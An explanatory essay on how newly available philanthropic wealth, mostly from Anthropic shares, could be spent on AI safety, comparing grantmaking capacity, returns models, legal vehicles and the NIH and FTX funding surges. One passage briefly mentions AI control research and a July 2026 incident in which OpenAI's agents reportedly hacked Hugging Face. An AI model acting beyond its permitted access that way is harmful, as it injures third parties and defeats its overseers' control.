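# How to spend large sums on AI safety: grants, politics, media, hiring, incubators and purchase commitments compared

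## The money available and what limits its use

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research into how AI systems behave and how people can control them, as well as policy work, security and public advocacy. This work is done by frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), universities, government institutes and nonprofits. The nonprofits depend mostly on a few large donors. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, estimates that all AI safety spending in 2017 came to about $9 million. In 2026, safety nonprofits alone spend about $1 billion a year.

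Donors may soon have far more than that to give. Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes Claude, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its employees have promised about a fifth of its shares to public purposes. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. What such sums can achieve for AI safety depends on how much the field can use in a year and how much good the last dollar spent does.

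### What Anthropic and its people have promised

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the Fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns and that may give to nonprofits or pay money directly to groups of people. The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, which UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* gives as the offering price of $83 a share. The next threshold is therefore about $124.50. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) values the Fund's 846.8 million shares at about $74 billion, based on the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November. Because Anthropic owns the Fund, it controls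 the shares until the Fund pays them out, and US law sets no deadline for doing so.

When employees give vested shares to charity, Anthropic adds non-voting "Class N" shares. The match is three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for staff whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of the employees take part. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, Class N shares generally become ordinary Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so their lack of voting rights does not make them hard to sell.

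Anthropic employees have already donated some of this money. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* found a $2 billion expense in the prospectus for matching the shares that employees gave away in August. Anthropic settled the expense in October with about 28 million Class N shares. At match ratios of one to three company shares per employee share, the employees' gifts must have been worth between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion. The gifts and match together come to something like $3–4 billion, or three to four years of the safety nonprofits' present spending, though the donors can give it to any charitable cause.

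The largest pledge, and the least binding, comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who say they will give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that 80% at $112 billion at the offering price. The shareholdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* support this figure. The seven hold about 1.7 billion shares between them, and 80% of those at $83 each comes to $113 billion. In its prospectus, however, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Faisal notes, and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open.

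### How TechCrunch reached $156 billion

The best-known total, $156 billion, comes from the technology news site TechCrunch. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) breaks it down into $80 billion for the Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in company matching. The Fund's $80 billion is the value of its 847 million shares at about $95 each. Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September, and these are worth a little over $52 billion at the same price. The match is about 2.3 times the pledges, so longer-serving staff must account for roughly two-thirds of the pledges by value.

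The founders' $112 billion cannot be in that total. Faisal later put the pool at $144 billion and counted the founders among its three channels, but the founders and the Fund alone would exceed that by more than $40 billion. The $144 billion is TechCrunch's sum recalculated at a share price of $87.64 instead of $95. Anthropic's own broader count does include the founders. In that count, the Fund, the founders' pledge and the employee scheme together cover roughly 20% of the shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, or about $300 billion at the listing valuation.

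None of these totals is cash. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and fell 13% on its second, which cut the $156 billion by about $20 billion. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some may never fulfil their pledges. Turning the whole $156 billion into cash would mean selling about 1.6 billion shares, two-thirds more than the 980 million in the public offering, and sales on that scale could push the price down.

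No one has set the money aside for AI safety, either. The one commitment linked to the Fund so far is $200 million to study AI's effect on workers. UA.News lists this as the Fund's first commitment, while Anthropic describes it as an earlier promise by the company and gives labour markets as an example of work the Fund might extend. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that employees' gifts will lean towards AI safety research and groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. That movement also cares about global poverty and animal welfare, and charities in both fields are getting ready. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has raised investment this year to supply many more of the mobile phones its recipients need.

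Many of the gifts will also be slow to reach working organisations. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds (DAFs), charitable accounts whose donors take the tax deduction at once and recommend grants later. A gift to a DAF counts as charity on the day the shares arrive, but a working organisation may wait years to receive any of it. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, sees reasons to expect more urgency from AI donors than from earlier technology donors, but he finds that few technology executives have so far "actually managed to empty the safe".

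The OpenAI Foundation's wealth has similar limits. AI Coachella Valley (2026) put its holding in June at about 26% of OpenAI, or roughly $220 billion at the March funding round's valuation of $852 billion. The Foundation has committed $25 billion, a little over a tenth of that, but has set no date for spending it. Its programmes include life science and community work, which can absorb large grants more easily than AI safety can. Some safety groups could not accept its money, because organisations that test OpenAI's models need funders with no stake in the results.

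### Estimates for AI safety alone

In spring 2026, people in the field estimated how much philanthropic money could go to AI safety. Their figures ranged from $40 billion to almost $100 billion, most of it from Anthropic shares. These are personal judgements about what a few hundred people will want to do with their wealth, so the wide range is unsurprising. Anthropic's offering price was about 40% above the price in its May funding round, so the same reasoning would now give higher figures.

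Such sums far exceed what safety organisations would use at $1 billion a year, but the size of the surplus depends partly on the stock market. Some conclude that there is about thirty times more money than these organisations can use. That estimate treats eight years of spending at $1 billion a year as costing only about $2 billion today, which requires the unspent money to grow by about half every year. With no growth, the eight years cost $8 billion, and $100 billion is about twelve times as much.

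The estimates of value matter more to a donor than the totals. On the same rough view, good opportunities remain, but they are several times worse than the average of what the field already funds, and the value of an extra dollar would fall by about another half if spending doubled. Nobody has measured this. The view is based on the tendency for the strongest people and organisations to get money first, and for the first hundred people in a field to work on its most important problems, so even equally able newcomers take up less important ones.

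### Marginal impact and the logarithmic model

Marginal impact is the good done by the next dollar, not the average across all dollars spent, so a field with an excellent record may still have little use for more money. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money. If a donor gives $1 million to a group that another funder was about to support, the group does what it would have done anyway, and the donor's counterfactual impact is whatever the other funder does with the $1 million it keeps.

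Absorptive capacity is the amount an organisation or field can spend in a year before the value of the last dollar falls below the funder's minimum. It therefore depends on the funder's standards as well as the organisation or field.

A simple model connects these ideas. Let S be the field's annual spending in billions of dollars, and let

impact = k ln S

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that sets the scale. The slope of this curve is the marginal impact:

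marginal impact = k/S

Each doubling of S then halves the value of the next dollar, in line with the spring estimate. The formula gives an impact of zero at $1 billion because of the choice of unit, so only differences in impact are meaningful.

If spending rises from $1 billion to $10 billion a year, annual impact rises by k ln 10, or about 2.3k, and marginal impact falls to a tenth of its starting value. The first additional billion adds k ln 2, or about 0.69k, while the last adds about 0.11k, less than a sixth as much. A funder willing to spend until the marginal dollar does one-fifth as much good as it does today would stop at $5 billion a year, which is the field's absorptive capacity for that funder. A funder with a threshold of one-tenth would stop at $10 billion.

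*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts 2019 funding at about $40 million, which allows a rough check. If returns are logarithmic, the average dollar added between that level and $1 billion did a little over three times as much good as the next dollar would do now, which fits "several times worse".

The model has no clock in it, and organisations need time to grow. If they can at most double their spending each year, the path from $1 billion looks like this:

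| Year | Spending ($bn) | Value of the next dollar (2026 = 1) | Total spent from 2027 on ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2027 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2028 | 4 | 1/4 | 6 |
| 2029 | 8 | 1/8 | 14 |
| 2030 | 10 | 1/10 | 24 |

If spending doubles each year from $1 billion, it reaches $8 billion in the third year and $10 billion in the fourth. By the end of the fourth year, the field will have spent $24 billion, which is about a quarter of the high estimate of available money but more than half of the low one. Doubling every year may be optimistic. Growth from $40 million in 2019 to $1 billion in 2026 averages about 58% a year, and at that rate spending would take five years to rise from $1 billion to $10 billion. The comparison is rough because the 2019 figure covers only money from effective altruists.

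The curve could be wrong in several ways. A logarithm always rises, so in the model bad spending is merely wasteful, but a clumsy political campaign or a wave of poor research can set a field back. The curve is also smooth, whereas some projects achieve nothing below a certain size. A promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, for example, must be large enough to persuade a company to build a factory. For such projects, the second half of the money is worth more than the first. New ways to spend money could also raise k, for example if AI systems become good enough at safety research for donors to buy their labour in bulk. Finally, a single curve hides large differences within the field. Technical research may have plenty of money while some kind of policy work has almost none, and a donor who finds that work starts near the steep end of a separate curve.

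The form of payment also affects how much money reaches the field and when. An ordinary grant is push funding, in which the donor pays in advance for effort and bears the loss if the work produces nothing. Prizes and purchase commitments are pull funding, in which the donor promises money in advance but pays only for a result. A pull fund of $1 billion may pay out nothing for years, so its size is a poor guide to how much the field absorbs in the meantime. The people doing the work must also find other money to cover their costs until they succeed.

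### Which legal vehicle may pay for what

US law restricts how money can be spent, depending on where the donor has put it. The numbers in the table refer to sections of the tax code.

| Vehicle | Tax deduction | Lobbying | Elections | Duty to spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Yes | Limited | None for or against candidates | No fixed share |
| Private foundation, also 501(c)(3) | Yes, with lower ceilings | Almost none | None for or against candidates | About 5% of assets a year |
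| Donor-advised fund | Yes, at once | Only through charities it supports | None | No fixed share |
| Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | No | Unlimited | Some, if not its main activity | No fixed share |
| Super PAC | No | Not its function | Unlimited, without gifts to candidates or coordination with them | No fixed share |
| LLC | Only for its gifts to charities | Yes | Yes, within election law | No fixed share |

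Shares that an Anthropic employee has moved into a DAF can fund research, training or public education, but not a super PAC. An LLC could in principle spend on politics, but Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political giving with the equity in its Public Benefit Fund. Political money must therefore come from individuals, who give it after tax and without a match. When a long-serving employee gives one $83 share to charity, the company adds three more, for a total of $332. The same share sold for a political gift yields $83 minus capital gains tax. If the matching shares go where the donor wants them, a dollar given to politics has to do more than four times as much good as a dollar given to charity to be the better choice. It may well do so, because so few donors will give to politics on those terms.

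Direct gifts to a candidate are separately capped at $7,000 per donor for the primary and general election together in the 2026 cycle, so a thousand small donors can together give a candidate more than any one billionaire can give directly.

### Spending now or waiting

The table of annual doublings also shows what a donor gains by giving early. If the field doubles its spending every year, the value of the next dollar halves every year, so money held back has to double each year to keep up. The required growth is higher if the money might come too late. If each year brings a one-in-five chance that AI development reaches a point after which donations no longer help, the money must grow by 150% a year to break even.

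Anthropic's shares have cleared that hurdle. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025 and $25.91 in February 2026, according to Protos, and $83 at the listing. An employee who sold shares at $25.91 in the company's April 2026 buying round and donated the proceeds gave less than a third of what the same shares would have fetched seven months later, so donors who waited did better financially. For its value to double every year until late 2029, Anthropic would have to reach $12 trillion, and a donor who plans on that is keeping most of their charity budget in a single stock.

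Donors have reasons to wait besides investment returns. Grantmakers, the people who investigate proposals and decide or recommend which to fund, are scarce. A rush of money gives them less time for each decision and attracts applicants who care mainly about the money. Donors will also know more in two years about which kinds of safety work succeed.

The case for giving early is that some things cannot be bought later at any price. An evaluation group needs years to earn the trust of governments and developers. A researcher who starts training in 2027 may be leading a team in 2030, and the ideas that legislators adopt early tend to shape later policy. Early grants also increase the number of organisations able to take large sums afterwards, which the logarithmic model does not include. If donors all wait for the Anthropic shares to unlock, the field will be no larger than today's when the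 money arrives, and returns will diminish faster than if some donors had given earlier.

Funders also get into the habit of holding money. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The institute reportedly still holds several hundred million dollars and paid out only about $30 million in 2025. Even established funders often take three to six months to decide on a good proposal.

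On balance, the argument for speed is strongest for small and early grants for founders, training, new organisations and anything with a political deadline. These grants cost little compared with the sums above, and they determine how much money the field can absorb later. The argument is much weaker for the tens of billions, which existing organisations could not spend well in 2027 even if the shares were free to sell. A donor whose wealth is still in locked shares can borrow against future gifts, if the lock-up terms allow it. The donor can also arrange a swap, in which someone with cash gives to AI safety now and the donor supports that person's preferred cause after the spring.

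## Coefficient Giving's growth to over $1 billion a year

The most direct way to put more money into AI safety is to make more and larger grants. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has done this on a larger scale than any other funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also funds other causes, such as malaria and farm animal welfare.

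Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. By September, it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

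These figures are commitments, some covering two or three years, so grantees' annual spending is growing more slowly. The totals also depend on what counts as AI safety. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation funded mainly by Coefficient, gives a higher 2025 figure of over $400 million, apparently because it includes more kinds of work.

Coefficient was unsure that it would grow this fast. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, Alexander Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. He wanted some of his staff to help start organisations that could take large sums in 2027 and 2028, even if that meant moving less money now. Six months later, the 2026 total was on track to be almost three times the 2025 figure. Hiring probably doesn't explain most of this rapid growth. Coefficient had also simplified its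 approvals and begun to make much larger grants.

### Fewer approvals, larger grants

A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. Staff have also shortened investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the funder's minimum standard. The technical safety team had already changed its approval process in 2025 for a request for proposals, a public call for research it wants to fund. The team gave $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024.

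An extra approval is worth having if it prevents enough bad grants to make up for the delay. If the value of a dollar halves every year, a month-long review reduces the value of every grant it delays by about 6%. To break even, it would have to stop about one in eighteen of the grants it reviews, assuming those grants would have achieved nothing. Few reviews can do that for renewals of strong organisations. Review is easier to justify for grants that might do harm, because stopping a single one may make up for many delays.

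Most of Coefficient's grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from this year. The largest for AI safety is $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation. Coefficient also encourages existing grantees to propose bigger plans, with more money for computing power and for salaries competitive with those at AI companies.

Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will get more than $70 million over two years. Redwood helped develop AI control, which seeks to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to get around its safeguards. Its chief scientist also helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the grant at $36 million, roughly one year's share of Coefficient's figure.

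Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI trends, with $68 million over three years. Coefficient describes this as more than double its support over the previous four years, so its average contribution will rise from less than $8.5 million a year to almost $23 million. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, expand its work on benchmarks and data, and add programmes on the economics of AI. Its past success is good evidence that the first third of the new budget will be well spent. The other two-thirds will pay for work that Epoch has not done before or has done only on a smaller scale, and the marginal impact of the extra money depends on that work.

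Coefficient's fastest publicised approval came 12 days after the first conversation. It was for an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. This speed is unlikely to be typical, since evaluations at Coefficient "regularly take months", according to *What’s wrong with grantmaking?* (2026). Tsimerman's ability was also unusually easy to check. It is much harder to know whether top mathematicians will choose useful safety problems, and a longer investigation might not have settled that.

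Together with Resolution, these grants come to more than $300 million. A funder can therefore reach $1 billion a year with relatively few decisions if it finds enough organisations that can each use tens of millions.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient still says staff time is the main limit on its impact. A quick, low-confidence estimate is that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants in March 2026. A wider definition that includes programme heads and advisers gives 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17–33 million.

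Coefficient's technical team has a heavier load. Jake Mendel, one of its grantmakers, reported late last year that it had three investigators and would make over $140 million in grants in 2025 (Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*). The final total was $157 million across 200 grants, or about $52 million and nearly 70 grants per investigator. At 1,800 working hours a year, each investigator had about 27 hours per grant, including time spent on rejected proposals and advice to existing grantees. The team grew during the year, so the load may have been heavier.

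In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient managing director Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Employing an investigator who costs $500,000 a year and moves $50 million would add only 1% to the cost of the grants.

At $52 million per person, a field that spends $10 billion a year would need about 190 investigators, or about 600 at $17 million. Hiring has been too slow to reach either number soon. A contributor to the forum discussion *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers* compared Coefficient's staff lists and found that its programme staff had grown by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or about 26–36% a year. At 30% a year, a workforce of 45 would take five and a half years to reach 190.

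Coefficient wants to hire people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them prefer to stay in research. Some can also earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at an AI company. When Mendel got his offer, he was the only remaining candidate. In May 2026 Coefficient extended another application deadline because too few people had applied. Junior staff can learn quickly, and several whom Muehlhauser's team hired straight from university were directing large sums within 18 months. But each needs a manager, and experienced managers are harder to find.

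In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the writer Scott Alexander questioned whether the shortage is as severe as Coefficient says. He pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people with other jobs as temporary grantmakers. They spend a month or two looking for groups that seem good and short of money, then direct millions of dollars to them. Alexander, who has done this himself, argued that Coefficient should copy the method if it works, and that the Fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

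Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from other donors, its extra work may fall below Coefficient's standard, Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack time to look again, or it may be waiting in the queue. More staff would help only with the last two. He also expects new staff to spend much of their time identifying gaps, designing organisations to fill them and recruiting founders, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications. Coefficient closed one of its requests for proposals to free staff for that work.

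Another commenter compared about 50 grantmakers with 1,400 people working in AI safety. That gives 28 people per grantmaker, or roughly three average organisations, which seems manageable. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the better comparison is with everyone who could work in the field if funded. The critic objected that this group is almost unlimited.

The shortage looks most serious for starting new organisations. For renewals it is partly a choice, because Coefficient could hire less exceptional people or review proposals less closely. Mendel argues that lowering the hiring standard would do long-term damage, but accepts that Coefficient may have the balance wrong.

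### Whether the new grants are as good as the old

According to Mendel, the technical team roughly tripled its headcount and its grants in a year, and the team thinks impact per dollar "has stayed about the same". Under the logarithmic model, it should have fallen. Mendel's explanation is that grantmakers create opportunities as well as choose between them. They write calls for research, persuade people to enter the field and push applicants to attempt more. A colleague adds that without Mendel's knowledge of theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), the team would have made fewer and worse grants in those areas. New specialists who open neglected areas could therefore offset the predicted fall.

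In one detailed example Mendel gives, the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing power, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal. They later founded Theorem, which develops ways to prove that software is correct. Both say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. This is useful evidence that a grantmaker can change what people attempt, but Mendel chose the example himself. He also mentions the company's high valuation, which reflects its commercial prospects more than its effect on safety.

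There is much less evidence for the claim about the whole portfolio. Mendel made it in a post meant to recruit colleagues, when many of the grants were less than a year old. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers mostly judge proposals by rules of thumb, gut feeling, discussion and the results of similar grants, so there is probably no firm measure of impact per dollar for comparing 2024 with 2025.

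Coefficient's older grants provide better evidence. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training programme. The first group had five fellows. MATS now takes several groups a year of around 100 fellows each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Its effect is still uncertain, because it accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and the people it selects might have entered the field anyway.

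A funder could test its own judgement in several ways:

- Investigators could write down forecasts when they recommend a grant, such as a 60% chance that the team will hire a named type of specialist within a year. Someone else would later score them.
- Outside experts could read work from a random sample of grants made before and after the expansion, without knowing which was which. If quality had held up, they should rate the two groups about equally.
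- The funder could follow the applicants it narrowly rejected. If they did just as well with other money, its grants to similar applicants probably changed little. If most gave up, the comparison would show what the money made possible.
- Two investigators could assess the same proposals separately. Frequent disagreement would mean that an applicant's success depends heavily on who happens to read the proposal.

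These tests would show whether a funder can predict results and whether its standards have slipped as its budget has grown, though none of them measures how much a grant reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. Following up with rejected applicants is especially valuable because a funder that studies only its grantees never learns about the good projects it missed.

### Training, regranting and simpler decisions

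People who want to become grantmakers have few places to learn. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* mentions a course on AI safety grantmaking that its writer is developing, and the charity incubator AIM has run a grantmaking training programme and published books on the subject. Practice may teach more, and one proposal would let people start by awarding very small grants, then give bigger budgets to those whose choices turn out well.

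A funder that gives its trainees only borderline applications will teach them the least valuable part of the job. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, advises new grantmakers to concentrate on opportunities many times better than the minimum. Berger similarly says that many of Coefficient's best grants were far above its standard, but only after staff had recruited a founder or in effect built the organisation.

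Regranting draws on people who do not want to leave their current jobs. Manifund, a nonprofit that runs an online funding platform, gives AI safety experts budgets that usually start at $100,000. These regrantors can approve a grant alone, and Manifund can pay the recipient in less than a week. It publishes every grant, often with the regrantor's reasons. When Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave $200,000 to the research group Forethought, he wrote that he had asked it to apply. Some regrantors also disclose conflicts of interest, which are common when regrantors and recipients work in the same small field.

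Regranting involves small sums. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows 22 regrantors making 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total. At its August rate, Coefficient commits that much in less than half a day. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, an average of about $13,700. Spending $100 million a year would take about 7,300 grants of that size. Regranting could absorb large sums only if each regrantor had a budget of millions, and a regrantor with $5 million to give away would need to investigate almost as carefully as a professional.

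Berger doubts that regranting saves much labour, since grantmakers have the same work to do whether they are on a funder's payroll or a grantee's. This is a fair objection to paying another organisation's full-time staff, but it applies less to Manifund, whose regrantors can use what they already know from their day jobs. Someone who sent Coefficient a list of about ten promising candidates found that many did not want to give up research entirely but would be interested in regranting.

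Large funders could also spend less time on each routine decision. They could standardise terms by setting grant sizes, reporting duties and renewal conditions in advance. An organisation that met its milestones might automatically receive next year's budget plus 30%, and investigators would look closely only at exceptions. Funders could also decide in batches, comparing similar proposals side by side and submitting the whole group for one approval. This could save a lot of time, since a single request for proposals can bring in 500 projects. An investigator who handles 70 grants a year would free nearly 600 hours, a third of the working year, by spending 10 hours instead of 27 on each of the 35 smallest.

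However, batches make some applicants wait, and a researcher choosing between a grant and a job offer may not be able to wait for the next deadline. Standard terms work best for travel, computing power, short research projects and ordinary renewals. They work poorly for new organisations, for which the investigator's advice may be as valuable as the money.

### More money through the same networks

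Faster grantmaking could also send more money to the same people. An investigator with little time will trust references from acquaintances, well-known institutions and groups that other funders already support. Someone in Lagos or Jakarta who does good work without a known employer takes longer to check, and may lose out if funders respond to a surge of money by shortening their investigations.

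A critic commenting on Mendel's post argued that most Coefficient grantmakers lack a deep understanding of the hardest technical problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On this view, Coefficient could fund such work, but few of its staff can recognise the best proposals, and hiring more people who think like the current staff would not help. The critic suggested that one grantmaker with this understanding might double the amount of really well-directed money.

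Coefficient accepts part of the criticism, admitting in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it has blind spots and was slow to expand technical safety funding as AI improved. It estimates that the opportunities it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety grants. Good Ventures does not want to fund everything that Coefficient recommends, and some conservative policy groups are more credible when conservatives fund them. Many grantees also want less than half of their money from any one source, so a new donor's dollar can allow them to accept another from Good Ventures. However, Good Ventures could have spent that second dollar elsewhere. The estimate predates this year's expansion, and the advantage should shrink as more donors fund these opportunities.

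Funding familiar people can be reasonable, because earlier good work may be the best predictor of good work, and some applicants lack support because several funders looked closely and said no. Muehlhauser adds that funders can find people outside the usual circle by actively searching. Much of Coefficient's success in creating new organisations has come from finding founders outside its staff's immediate networks. The mathematics institute should also bring in people who have never worked on AI safety.

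Manifund's record gives some support to both sides. Its regrantors have paid for a feature film, a young research group in Sydney and many small travel grants that a large funder would probably never consider. But the top five projects received $865,000, or 43% of the money in the latest cycle, and five regrantors separately chose Forethought. Regrantors who read the same research and know one another may form the same opinions even though they have separate budgets.

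In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* (2026), Austin Chen of Manifund contrasts about 100 new donors from Anthropic with a single donor, Dustin Moskovitz. A hundred people can make many more mistakes than one, and also more discoveries. But if most of them hire the same advisers, the number of independent judgements will hardly rise. Coefficient already advises dozens of other AI safety funders. A donor who wants to widen the field could reserve part of the budget for first-time grantees, pay scouts in places that existing funders rarely visit, or back a grantmaker who disagrees with Coefficient about what matters.

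New donors may not make the field's income much safer either. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major AI safety donor, have much of their wealth tied to AI, as Anthropic's employees do. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude and thought the true figure might be higher. Such a crash would reduce the wealth of old and new donors at the same time, just after organisations such as Epoch had hired staff for much larger budgets. Funders can reduce this risk by paying multi-year grants early or by selling enough shares to cover their existing commitments.

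## Two earlier funding surges: the NIH doubling and the FTX Future Fund

Earlier funding booms have ended just after organisations hired for them. Between 1998 and 2003 the US government roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its main funder of medical research, and then held it flat. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that launched in February 2022, committed about $132 million in its first four months. It collapsed that November, along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

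### The NIH doubling

In 1998 members of both parties in Congress wanted to double NIH spending over ten years. The Clinton administration chose to do it in five, and the Bush administration completed the increase in 2003. The annual budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, or by 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. It then grew by 3% in 2004, 2.2% in 2005 and not at all in the next two years, and by 2007 inflation had reduced its purchasing power by about 11%. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) used NIH records to follow the effects on researchers.

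While the money was growing, academic medical centres expanded and hired many young researchers on "soft money", meaning salaries that last only as long as the grants behind them. NIH's main grant to individual scientists, the R01, pays for a laboratory and its junior staff. Applications for new R01 projects went like this:

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Winners who succeeded with their original proposal | Average award |
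|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | 55% | $217,000 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | 51% | $345,000 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | 32% | $360,000 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | 28% | $383,000 |

Awards kept pace with applications until 2003. In 2006, NIH received 18% more applications than in 2003 but made 20% fewer awards. It had spent much of the budget increase on bigger grants, so although its 2006 budget was just over twice that of 1998, it made only 4% more new awards than in 1997. Scientists seeking their first major NIH grant did worse, winning 1,545 awards in 1998, 1,720 in 2003 and 1,384 in 2006.

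The total number of research grants NIH was funding stayed at around 46,000 to 47,000 between 2003 and 2006. Grants from the boom years were probably still running, which left less money for later applicants. Even successful applicants often had to revise and resubmit, which could delay a project by a year. In a passage reprinted in The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012), the economist Paula Stephan adds that faculty were spending more time writing and reviewing proposals.

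Much of the harm fell on postdocs, the junior scientists who do most of the hands-on work in a laboratory and hope to run their own. Their number in the biological sciences grew by 18% during the doubling, and many came from abroad. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20–30% of the larger group in the 2000s to find academic research jobs.

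The doubling does not explain all of this. The life sciences already had 0.77 postdocs for every tenured professor by 1999, up from 0.54 in 1987. The average age at which scientists won their first R01 had also been rising for decades, from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005. But NIH did not use the new money to reverse either trend.

### Why applications rose as the money ran short

It may seem odd that scientists applied more often when their chances got worse. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a simple model. A scientist can use only one grant, which is worth V. Each proposal costs c to write and succeeds with probability p, so a single proposal is worth pV − c on average. A second proposal helps only if the other one fails, so the gain from writing it is

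p(1 − p)V − c

Suppose writing a proposal takes effort worth a tenth of the grant's value, V. For a star scientist with a 90% chance of success, a second proposal adds 0.09V on average, because it matters only if the first fails, so it isn't worth writing. If budget cuts lower that chance to 70%, the second proposal adds 0.21V and is well worth writing. Some weaker applicants give up, but many strong ones now apply twice, which leaves them less time to review other people's work.

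*Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account by the same two economists in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that the competition may also make science more conservative, because applicants choose manageable, fashionable topics. AI safety applicants could do the same after a funding crash. The field's few dozen grantmakers would then have more proposals to read for every dollar they could give.

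### What the extra money bought

The doubling is hard to see in the publication record. The number of biomedical papers from US laboratories kept growing after 1999 at about the same rate as before. The share of US scientific articles in biology and medicine did not rise either, although those fields' share of the basic research budget had grown. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. Winning had only a small effect on how much they published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists.

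Jacob and Lefgren's comparison comes close to measuring marginal impact, because it covers the grants that a slightly smaller budget would have cut. But most of their data come from before the doubling, and a scientist who narrowly misses one grant may find another. The number of papers is also a poor guide to their quality, and nobody knows how many would have been published without the extra money. Most scientists believe the doubling sped up discovery. Freeman and Van Reenen don't rule that out, but they think a steadier increase might have achieved more.

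Their argument rests on adjustment costs, the costs of expanding, such as recruiting and training staff, equipping laboratories and disrupting work already under way. They assume that these costs rise faster than the expansion itself, so that opening five laboratories at once causes more than five times as much disruption as opening one. They write the number of working scientists in year t as

K<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t</sub> + (1 − δ)K<sub>t−1</sub>

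where I is the number of newly trained scientists who join that year and δ is the share who leave.

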